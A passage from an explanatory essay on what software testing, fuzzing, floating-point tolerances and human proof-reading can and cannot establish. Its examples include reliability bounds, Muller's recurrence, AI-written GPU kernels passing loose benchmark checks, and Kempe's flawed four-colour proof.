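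A common standard for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A tester with no prior belief would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to a billion more. A more confident observer gains little from a feasible test. In one example, the observer starts with a 45.8% probability that the program will run for a million hours without failing. A thousand failure-free hours raise this only to 50%.

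Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to failure grew only 3.7-fold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

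Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the same point in hours of testing. Suppose a flight control system may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then about ten billion hours, and the expected wait for even one failure is:

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
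|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They also rule out extrapolating from the progress of debugging. One program in their data failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement only after 23 bugs were fixed, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several separately written versions and voting on their outputs doesn't solve the problem either, since the versions can fail on the same inputs.

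The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely and that a computer can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. What a tester can show depends on how many tests the tester can run, and cheap computing has made simulated testing far more extensive. Littlewood and Strigini mention a planned British nuclear reactor whose protection system must fail on no more than one demand in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion simulated demands without a failure. At a second each, this is 95 years on one computer, or about five weeks on a thousand. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the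 test oracle can be trusted.

Few disputes about code involve requirements like these. But 300 passed tests only just rule out a failure rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level, and a function with that rate would fail about 100 times a day if it were called 10,000 times a day.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The tests have to match real use for the bound to hold. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs, and it differs from one user to another. Suppose a program that reads addresses passes 300 random tests, 270 in English and 30 in Arabic. The bound on the failure rate is 1% for someone whose addresses have the same mix, but 9.5% for someone who uses only Arabic, because only the 30 Arabic tests count. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use tests from one environment to predict reliability in another.

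The draws also have to be independent. If the 300 tests are trivial variations on ten inputs, they may be worth little more than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%. Earlier tests can influence later ones by leaving data in the program's memory or files. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of a calculator that receives "1+1" twice without a reset and so reads "1+11+1". Böhme suggests restoring exactly the same state before each test.

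Runs in real use aren't always independent either. A booking program that mishandles 29 February goes wrong on one day in 1,461, or about 0.07% of days. If it always uses the current date, it may run perfectly for four years and then fail for every customer on the same day. The long-run failure rate is little help in planning for that day.

A third assumption is that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the tests limit only the rate of detected failures, and the bound on the true rate is about 3/(nd). With 300 passes and an oracle that detects one failure in twenty, the bound rises from 1% to 20%. AI-written tests can be about this bad on difficult faults, as the experiments with wrong expected answers showed. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators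 looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero.

Finally, the tests must have been run on the current version of the code. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Strictly, the count of passes goes back to zero after every change, unless there is some other reason to think the change harmless. Rerunning the old tests isn't enough to restore the count. Once a programmer or an AI agent has edited the code to make 300 particular tests pass, those tests are no longer a random sample for judging the result, though 300 newly drawn tests would be.

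### Tests aimed at a likely fault

Hand-picked unit tests meet none of these sampling conditions. The programmer chooses inputs that seem important or awkward, regardless of how often they occur, and picks each one with the others in mind. The programmer then usually changes the code until every test passes. Passing three hundred of these tests therefore does not establish a 1% upper bound on the failure rate.

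Deliberately chosen tests can still be much better than random ones at finding a particular fault. The shop's discount program goes wrong only on orders of exactly 100 items. Suppose one order in 10,000 is that size. A random sample of 300 orders has about a 3% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance. A single test with an order of exactly 100 items finds the fault, provided the expected answer comes from the shop and not from the programmer's misreading.

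Böhme quotes John Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave correctly on one input and wrongly on the next. Passing at 99 and 101 items gives little reason to trust the program at 100. Random sampling avoids this problem because it supports a claim only about the share of inputs that fail, not about any particular input. To generalise from a hand-picked test, the programmer needs a reason to think that the input represents others, and that reason usually comes from reading the code. If the discount function only compares the number of items with 100, tests at 99, 100 and 101 are very strong evidence that it works for other numbers too.

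### Correctness, and inputs that an attacker chooses

Saying that a program rarely fails is a weaker claim than saying it is correct. Butler and Finelli point out that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that its failures look random only because its inputs vary. Java's binary search was incorrect for nine years, but its failure rate was zero for anyone who searched only small arrays.

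Random tests are poor at detecting this kind of fault. A wrong program with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the false-pass rate for such programs. Three hundred random tests pass 4.9% of programs that fail on one input in a hundred, and 99.97% of programs that fail on one in a million. The uniform prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and no number of passes can change that. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini treat the probability that a program is perfect as a separate quantity from a bound on its failure rate. They argue that sound development practices and proofs that bugs are absent count as evidence that a program is perfect.

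The difference matters most when someone is looking for the failing input. A login program might accept one particular 64-bit number in place of any password. Random tests at a million a second would take more than half a million years, on average, to find it. An attacker who reads the number in the code can make the program fail on every attempt. A bound on the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't apply here, because the attacker chooses the input.

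### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

Security testers often use a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes and other recognisable errors. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

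*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes a method from ecology for making this decision. An ecologist sampling insects in a forest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing method estimates this chance as the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of insects in the sample, because an insect that is the only one of its species would have been a discovery if the ecologist had caught it last. In fuzzing, inputs correspond to insects, and the branches of code they run correspond to species. If, after a million inputs, 20 branches have each been run by only one input, the estimated chance that the next input reaches new code is 20 in a million. An input that exposes a new error also counts as a discovery, so the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input finds a bug.

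If the inputs are independent draws and none has exposed a bug, the rule of three already gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which is tighter than the bound from the discovery rate. The discovery rate is useful mainly because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code, and the same counts can predict how much more it would reach with more time. Neither figure is the probability that the program has no bugs, and Böhme recounts an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no amount of fuzzing can give any confidence that a program has none. Both estimates cover only the inputs that this fuzzer generates and the errors it can recognise, so an attacker with a different method may find bugs much more easily.

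Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, measured how accurate such estimates are. The Good–Turing estimate counts branches and other pieces of code separately, although one input can reach a thousand of them at once. In their illustration, the hundredth input enters a new region of the program and the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code that no other input ran, which gives 0.03.

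They compared both estimates with what the fuzzer later found in eight real programs. Good–Turing's average error was larger than the true discovery rate in seven of them, and nearly 16 times as large in the worst case. For the database program SQLite, the true rate fell below one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes. The Good–Turing estimate fell below that level after 356 minutes, and the new estimate after 7.2. Both estimates greatly overstated the chance of finding an actual bug. On four programs with known bugs, the average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true chance for Good–Turing and 39 to 348 times for the new method.

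Those results are for blackbox fuzzing, where every input comes from the same distribution. Most popular fuzzers are greybox: they save inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the run continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that blackbox estimates are substantially too low for greybox fuzzing, and that a tester who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early. Existing corrections are rough. In Lee and Böhme's greybox experiments, a corrected estimate that uses only the inputs since the fuzzer last found new code was typically about 2,600 times too low. Another, which keeps separate counts for each saved input, was typically about 70 times too high, or 33 times with their improvement. Overestimates waste computer time, but underestimates can lead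 a tester to stop while the fuzzer is still likely to find something.

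## Checking programs that use rounded numbers

Tests of numerical code need a tolerance because computers round numbers. Rounding can also make two correct programs disagree in the last few digits, and it can produce a badly wrong answer that is the same on every run.

### How computers round

Most computers store fractions in binary floating point, following the IEEE 754 standard. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and a power of two that scales it. The usual format, double precision, has 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits. Single precision has 24, and bfloat16, a format common in AI, has only 8. Monniaux (2008) explains in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* that the standard requires each basic operation to return its exact result, rounded by default to the nearest number in the format. A long calculation therefore rounds at every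 step.

Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal cannot represent 1/3. The stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large, and their sum rounds to a number that prints as 0.30000000000000004. The stored value of 0.3 is slightly too small, so a test that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 fails by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Between 1 and 2, double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵² apart, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gap doubles at each power of two, and around 10¹⁶ it is 2. The exact value of 10¹⁶ + 1 therefore falls halfway between two neighbours, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 10¹⁶. This makes the order of the operations matter:

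- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0
- 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1

### A rerun that confirms the wrong answer

Rounding errors often stay small, but some calculations magnify them. A famous example comes from Jean-Michel Muller, and William Kahan devised a close relative of it. Each term depends on the previous two:

u(n+1) = 111 − 1130/u(n) + 3000/(u(n)u(n−1)), with u(0) = 2 and u(1) = −4

Rump, in *On recurrences converging to the wrong limit in finite precision*, shows that the exact sequence approaches 6, while double precision gives 100. A typical run looks like this:

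| n | Exact value | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 9.3784 | 9.3784 |
| 10 | 6.2744 | 6.2744 |
| 14 | 6.1159 | 6.1202 |
| 15 | 6.0947 | 6.1661 |
| 16 | 6.0777 | 7.2350 |
| 17 | 6.0639 | 22.0621 |
| 18 | 6.0527 | 78.5756 |
| 19 | 6.0436 | 98.3495 |

The recurrence has three fixed points, 5, 6 and 100. If two successive terms both equal one of these numbers, every later term does too. The general solution combines all three:

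u(n) = (A·100ⁿ⁺¹ + B·6ⁿ⁺¹ + C·5ⁿ⁺¹) / (A·100ⁿ + B·6ⁿ + C·5ⁿ)

Starting from 2 and −4 gives A = 0, B = −3 and C = 4. The powers of 6 outgrow the powers of 5, so the ratio approaches 6. But if A is nonzero, however small, the powers of 100 eventually outgrow both and the ratio approaches 100.

The computer stores 2, −4 and 18.5 exactly. The next term, 347/37, has no finite binary expansion, so the computer must round it. In the run above, rounding has the same effect as changing A from zero to a number about 10⁻²¹ in size. Near 6, each step multiplies the error by about 100/6, or 16.7. Near 100, each step shrinks the error to about 6% of its previous size. The sequence therefore moves away from 6 and settles at 100.

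Rerunning the program repeats the same roundings and gives 100 again. Using a different computer or rearranging the formula may change the size of A, but is very unlikely to bring it back to exactly zero. If a user and an AI assistant each write their own version in double precision, both will probably get the same wrong answer of 100. A rerun would confirm a wrong answer about as often as a right one, so getting the same answer again should hardly change anyone's confidence. Computing the sequence with exact fractions does help, because it gives 347/37 and then continues towards 6.

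The inputs can also be in dispute. Muller's original version started from 11/2 and 61/11. No binary format can store 61/11 exactly, so 100 is the correct limit for the numbers the computer actually holds, as Rump points out.

### Why two correct runs can differ

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may change the order in which a program adds numbers. It can add up a long list by keeping one total for the even positions and another for the odd ones, because many processors can do two additions at once. Monniaux found that Intel's compiler did this by default, while the compiler gcc did it only with an option that relaxes the rules of arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum into far more pieces, and how they combine the pieces can depend on the hardware and the size of the job.

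Many processors also have a fused operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once. If x = 1 + 2⁻³⁰, computing x² − (1 + 2⁻²⁹) with separate operations gives 0, because the square rounds to 1 + 2⁻²⁹. The fused operation gives the exact answer, 2⁻⁶⁰.

Older Intel processors kept intermediate results with 64 significant bits and a wider range of exponents, and rounded them to double precision only when moving them to memory. In an example from Monniaux, a program squares 10³⁰⁸ and then divides by 10³⁰⁸. It prints 10³⁰⁸ if the square stays in the processor and infinity if the square goes to memory first, because 10⁶¹⁶ is too large for double precision. Adding a line to print the intermediate value changed the final result, so a person investigating a discrepancy this way could make it appear or disappear.

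A user of the programming language OCaml reported a bug because the same program gave slightly different results in its two compiled forms, but OCaml was working as designed. One form rounded each result directly to 53 bits (double precision), while the other rounded it first to 64 bits and then to 53. For a few numbers, rounding twice gives a different answer from rounding once.

A mismatch in the last bits is therefore weak evidence of a bug. Suppose that 90% of correct rewrites of a numerical routine differ from the original in at least one bit, and every wrong rewrite does. A mismatch then multiplies the odds of a bug by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A large mismatch is usually stronger evidence, but not always. Monniaux reports that the sine of 14,885,392,687 came out as 1.671 × 10⁻¹⁰ on some systems and 1.4798 × 10⁻¹⁰ on another. The input is very close to a multiple of π, so the computed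 sine depends heavily on how many digits of π the system uses.

Language models turn such tiny differences into visibly different text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With greedy decoding, it always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). In one example, a model chose "know" on one setup, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another setup, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know", and the two answers diverged from there.

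In bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or about three answers. In single precision, the standard deviation was zero. On a larger set of 500 problems, it was 1.04 points in bfloat16. Answer lengths varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on the smaller set.

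A September 2025 paper from Thinking Machines Lab, which Willison (2025) quotes, argues that resending a prompt can produce a different answer mainly because the batch size changes with the load other users put on the server. Many people had blamed parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte describe the paper's remedy, which is to make each calculation independent of the batch size. This makes the output repeatable, but no more accurate.

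### What a tolerance accepts

A common rule for applying a tolerance accepts an output if

|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. The right values depend on the calculation, the number format and the size of the inputs. Choosing them badly can produce a high rate of false passes or false failures.

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI-written GPU routines, called "kernels" (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a model writes a fast replacement for a routine in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the benchmark compares their outputs on a few random inputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that on 4 of 60 problems, an output of all zeros passes at the 0.01 tolerance used for bfloat16.

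One of these problems is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The rows in the test have 393,216 entries, so the correct entries average about 0.0000025, thousands of times smaller than the tolerance. An AI-written routine applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 entries, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It passed, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. Another routine wrote only 0.3% of its output and also passed. The team investigated it only because its measured speed, 283 times that of the original, was physically impossible.

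Checking that each row adds up to 1, or measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output, would have caught both routines. Agarwal and colleagues also saw apparent errors of 140% in three correct routines, because their test setup had given each routine and its reference different random weights.

A tighter tolerance can reject correct work. *MKEvolve* (2026) planted five common mistakes in an attention block, a component of language models, and ran the correct version and each faulty one 20 times in bfloat16:

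| | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs rejected | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planted bugs caught | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The stricter test rejects everything, including correct programs, so its rejection of every buggy program doesn't show that it can detect bugs. For some bugs no tolerance works, because the largest error in a correct run exceeds the smallest error in a faulty one. In another component, a wrong approximation to one function could not be distinguished from ordinary rounding in the final output, but was easy to detect immediately after the step that used it. Checking each intermediate result, with a tolerance measured from correct runs, caught four of the five attention bugs, one of them in only 12 of 20 runs.

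Too strict a tolerance can distort other measurements too. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that 0.0001 is too tight for correct routines that add numbers in a different order, since their errors can approach 0.0006. Because the stricter test changed which routines counted, the measured speed of GPT-5.5's routines on the benchmark's simplest problems rose from 0.90 times PyTorch's with a tolerance of 0.001 to 1.25 times with 0.0001.

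Tests sometimes miss bugs more because of their inputs than their tolerance. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted nine bugs of a kind that language models produce, and all nine passed a test at one fixed input size. A test that varied the sizes and compared results with a double-precision reference caught all nine and accepted all 15 correct routines. One faulty softmax worked on rows of 256 entries but failed on rows of 3. Sarkar chose the bugs, so the result cannot show how common they are in practice.

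In a larger audit, Shah and Shrestha (2026, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*) checked 2,638 routines that an AI system had written and another project had already accepted. Of these, 1,043 (39.5%) failed a check that involved no tolerance. In 868 cases the routine returned an ordinary number where the reference returned infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as 0/0). Without the check for this mismatch, 229 (8.7%) still fail. Whether the 868 are wrong depends on what the routine is for. A strict replacement should reproduce a NaN, because it is a sign that something has gone wrong, but someone who never uses inputs that produce infinity or NaN may not care.

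KernelBench's usual test accepted 1,487 routines that Shah and Shrestha's full set of checks rejected, and it rejected only 14 that the full set accepted. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 broken outright, 8 wrong only under a stricter tolerance and 7 outside the scope of the audit.

Shah and Shrestha also cite an experiment by Sarkar from which both error rates can be calculated, whereas none of the figures above is a false-pass rate. With the original tolerances, 662 of 2,467 runs of faulty routines passed, a false-pass rate of 26.8%, and none of the 1,882 correct runs failed. Adjusting the tolerances to each type of calculation cut the false-pass rate to 17.6%, but 20 correct runs (1.1%) then failed. With the adjusted tolerances, a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by about 5.6 instead of 3.7, but a failure is no longer conclusive evidence of a fault,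 as it had been in this sample.

### Proofs that assume exact numbers

Someone might hope to avoid tolerances by proving that the formula is right. But a proof about real numbers applies to a program only if rounding cannot break it. Monniaux gives an example adapted from code in a safety-critical system. The function brings an angle x, in degrees, into the range from −180 to 180:

result = x − 360 × floor((x + 180)/360)

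"Floor" rounds down to a whole number. (x + 180)/360 equals a whole number k plus a fraction t, where t is at least 0 and less than 1, so the result is 360t − 180, which is always in range. This proof is complete for real numbers.

Now let x be the largest double-precision number below 180, which is 180 − 2⁻⁴⁵. The exact value of x + 180 is 360 − 2⁻⁴⁵, but numbers just below 360 are 2⁻⁴⁴ apart, and the computer rounds the sum to 360. The floor is then 1 instead of 0, and the function returns −180 − 2⁻⁴⁵, which is slightly out of range.

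The error is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, but a program might use the angle to look up a value in a table. It would then read whatever is in memory just before the table. In an example Monniaux constructed, this made the program return about 2.8 × 10²⁹⁴.

Testers had tried the points where the function jumps and points slightly to either side, but not the adjacent floating-point numbers. With optimisation turned on, the compiler kept extra digits and the error disappeared. Monniaux found the error because Astrée, a program analyser that accounts for rounding, could not confirm the range. For a device that calls the function 100,000 times a second with random angles, Monniaux estimates one failure in about 4,000 years. A hundred thousand such devices running continuously would produce a failure about every two weeks.

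Neural network verifiers can have the same weakness. They try to prove that no small change to an image will alter how a network classifies it, and many reason as if the network used real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples in three steps:

1. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier only just certified it as safe.
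2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image, within the permitted limits, until the real program misclassified it.

Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each needed its own search. The attack relied on specially dimmed images, so it doesn't show how often the problem affects ordinary ones. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples for unaltered test images too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested.

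### What the remedies establish

Rerunning the program at **higher precision** is the easiest recheck. If the answer changes substantially, rounding was probably affecting it. An unchanged answer is encouraging but proves nothing. In Muller's recurrence, each extra 1.2 decimal digits delays the drift towards 100 by only about one step. Rump gives a similar recurrence whose exact limit is 36. From one pair of starting values, formats with 8, 11 and 24 significant bits all give 36 because their rounding errors happen to cancel, while formats with 53, 64 and 113 bits all give 42. A programmer who rechecked the 53-bit result at 64 and then 113 bits would see the same wrong answer each time.

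**Interval arithmetic** replaces each number with a lower bound, always rounded down, and an upper bound, always rounded up, so the exact answer to the formula must lie between them. For Muller's recurrence, the interval for the 17th term has to contain both the exact value, 6.06, and the double-precision value, 22.06. The width of the interval reveals a problem that rerunning the program would not, although it doesn't give the right answer. Intervals can also become uselessly wide even when the ordinary result is accurate. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated.

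An interval also bounds the exact answer, but the output of another program that rounds differently may fall outside it. Szász and colleagues prove that verifiers based on interval analysis have this problem. To cover the deployed program, the bounds must allow for every order and precision of operations it might use.

**Backward error analysis** checks whether the computed answer is the exact answer to a slightly different problem. When a computer adds x and y in double precision, it returns (x + y)(1 + d), where d is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in size. This is the exact sum of x(1 + d) and y(1 + d). A method is called backward stable if its answers are always exact for slightly changed inputs. Such a method can be judged acceptable if the inputs are measurements with errors larger than these changes.

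Whether the answer is accurate also depends on the condition number, which measures how much a small relative change in the inputs can affect the result. For 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ it is about 2 × 10¹⁶, so a relative change of 10⁻¹⁶ in the inputs can alter the answer by 200%, enough to explain the computed result of 0. Similarly, 100 is the exact limit of Muller's recurrence after a tiny change to one early term. The analysis can show that the program did its arithmetic well and that the problem was too sensitive to small changes for double precision.

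**Formally verified rounding bounds** are bounds on rounding error that come with a formal proof. *Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa* (2008) describes Gappa, a tool that derives such bounds for short numerical programs and produces proofs that a proof assistant can check. The angle function can return a value slightly below −180, so a proof would have to use a slightly lower limit. From that limit, the programmer would know to protect the table from an index of −1.

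Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, which no set of tests could do here. But it depends on the compiled program performing the same operations, in the same order and precision, as the proof assumes. If the compiler reorders a sum or fuses two operations, the bound may no longer apply, even though the source code and proof are unchanged.

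## How errors in written proofs get past human readers

For two decades, readers of *Programming Pearls* accepted Bentley's proof that binary search was correct, although the proof didn't cover the case where a sum is too large for the computer to store. Nearly every informal proof leaves out steps, and much of checking one is filling them in.

A proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number can be one line: (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). The reader has to know that every odd number has the form 2a + 1, rearrange the terms, and notice that a + b + 1 is a whole number. A formal proof from the axioms of arithmetic would need several steps for each of these. Hardly anyone would want to read all those steps, and they would make the idea harder to see.

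### Omissions, gaps and fatal errors

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding 1. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. The proof doesn't explain why every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, but the omission is harmless because the fact is true and easy to look up.

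People often misremember the ending of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and claim that the product of the listed primes plus 1 is prime. This is false, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. Neither 59 nor 509 is on the list, so changing "is prime" to "has a new prime factor" fixes the proof.

Now suppose someone adapts the argument to primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. They multiply the listed primes together, multiply by 4 and add 1. The result is also one more than a multiple of 4, so they conclude that it has a new prime factor of the same kind. But if the list contains only 5, the result is 21, or 3 × 7, and both factors are one *less* than a multiple of 4. This error is fatal because the failed step was supposed to produce the new prime.

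A different construction does prove that there are infinitely many primes of this kind. A wrong proof can have a true conclusion, just as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4. Two people in a dispute can both be right if one is defending the theorem and the other is attacking the proof.

It can take a long time to find out whether a gap in a proof can be repaired. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a gap was found within months. For most of the next year, nobody knew whether the error was fatal. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, found a way around it in September 1994.

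### Where errors hide

Some kinds of error turn up again and again:

- **A missed case.** To prove that x² is at least x for every real number, someone might argue that multiplying x by itself cannot shrink it if x is 1 or more, and that the square cannot be negative if x is 0 or less. Both arguments are right, but the square of 1/2 is 1/4.
- **Swapped quantifiers.** For every number there is a larger one, but there is no one number larger than all the others. Ordinary English blurs the distinction. "Every referee found a mistake" doesn't tell us whether it was the same mistake.
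- **A theorem cited without its hypotheses.** A continuous function on an interval of finite length has a greatest value if the interval includes both endpoints. On the interval from 0 to 1 without the 0, the function 1/x has none.
- **A wrong sign.** A proof can safely divide by x² + 1, which is never zero for a real x. If the correct expression is x² − 1, the division fails at x = 1.
- **An "obvious" claim that is false.** If the terms of a sum shrink towards zero, the total may seem bound to be finite. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. It takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to pass 100, so adding them up on a computer would not expose the mistake.

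An error that is easy to see in isolation can get past readers of a long paper. Hundreds of sound lines surround the faulty one, and a reader who already believes the conclusion has little reason to stop and check it.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

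Kempe first showed that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He then supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with the fewest regions. Removing a region with at most five neighbours leaves a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. The region is then put back. If its neighbours use at most three colours, it can take a remaining one. If they use all four, some regions must be recoloured to free a colour for it.

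Kempe used chains for this. The red–green chain of a red region consists of every red or green region you can reach from it without passing through another colour. Swapping the two colours throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because no region bordering the chain is red or green.

This works when the uncoloured region has four neighbours, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in clockwise order. If the red neighbour's red–green chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping the chain's colours frees red. If it does, the chain and the uncoloured region form a ring that separates yellow from blue. The yellow neighbour's yellow–blue chain cannot cross the ring, so swapping that chain's colours frees yellow.

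With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Say the clockwise order is red, blue, yellow, green, blue. Kempe argued as follows:

1. If no red–yellow chain joins the red neighbour to the yellow one, or no red–green chain joins it to the green one, a single swap frees red.
2. Otherwise the red–yellow chain separates the first blue neighbour from the green one. Swapping blue and green in the first blue neighbour's chain therefore turns it green and leaves the green neighbour alone.
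3. The red–green chain separates the second blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow in the second blue neighbour's chain turns it yellow and leaves the yellow neighbour alone.
4. No neighbour is blue any more, so the region can be blue.

Steps 2 and 3 are each valid alone but may not be valid together. The red–yellow and red–green chains can cross at a red region, and then the areas where the two swaps happen can touch. Step 2 turns some green regions blue, and step 3 turns some yellow regions blue. If one of those green regions borders one of those yellow ones, two neighbouring regions end up blue. Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help, because the first can break the red–green chain that the second relies on.

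In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem fails. The map can be coloured with four colours, so it refutes the argument but not the theorem. Heawood used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check a very large number of cases.

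Readers in the 1880s could have checked every sentence about a single swap and found nothing wrong. To find the error, they needed to ask whether two swaps that were harmless separately were still harmless when made together. Trying a few small maps by hand would probably not have prompted that question.

### How mathematicians check proofs

For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. When they doubted a step, they sometimes built a rigorous proof of it, and sometimes settled for an informal argument or tried the step on examples. How they checked also depended on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof. Trying examples is a form of testing, so a reader who does this can miss a faulty step, as a test suite can miss a bug, if none of the examples is a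 case where it fails. With only eight participants, the study describes these methods but doesn't establish how often they fail.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short purported proofs. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, apparently looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. The mathematicians still disagreed about whether some of the proofs were valid.

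In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock gave 109 research mathematicians a single argument to evaluate. The argument's conclusion is the standard result that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. For any power k other than −1, an integral of xᵏ is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1). As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x and xᵏ approaches 1/x, which seems to give the result.

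The unstated assumption is that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is not always true. A spike of height n and width 1/n just to the right of zero always has area 1, but as n grows, the height at every fixed point is eventually 0. The limit of the areas is therefore 1, while the area under the limit is 0. The assumption is true for xᵏ because, as k approaches −1, xᵏ approaches 1/x uniformly between 1 and any fixed positive number.

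Just over a quarter of the 109 mathematicians judged the argument valid, and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of the mathematicians who accepted it kept to their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection that others had raised.

The theorem is true and a sentence or two would fill the gap, so a mathematician could see the gap and regard it as a harmless omission. For that reason, it would be a mistake to treat that quarter as a false-pass rate. Two readers may agree on every mathematical fact and still disagree about whether the argument is a proof. Asking whoever defends a disputed step to write out the missing reason is usually more productive than debating that question.

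### One sign error, three withdrawn papers

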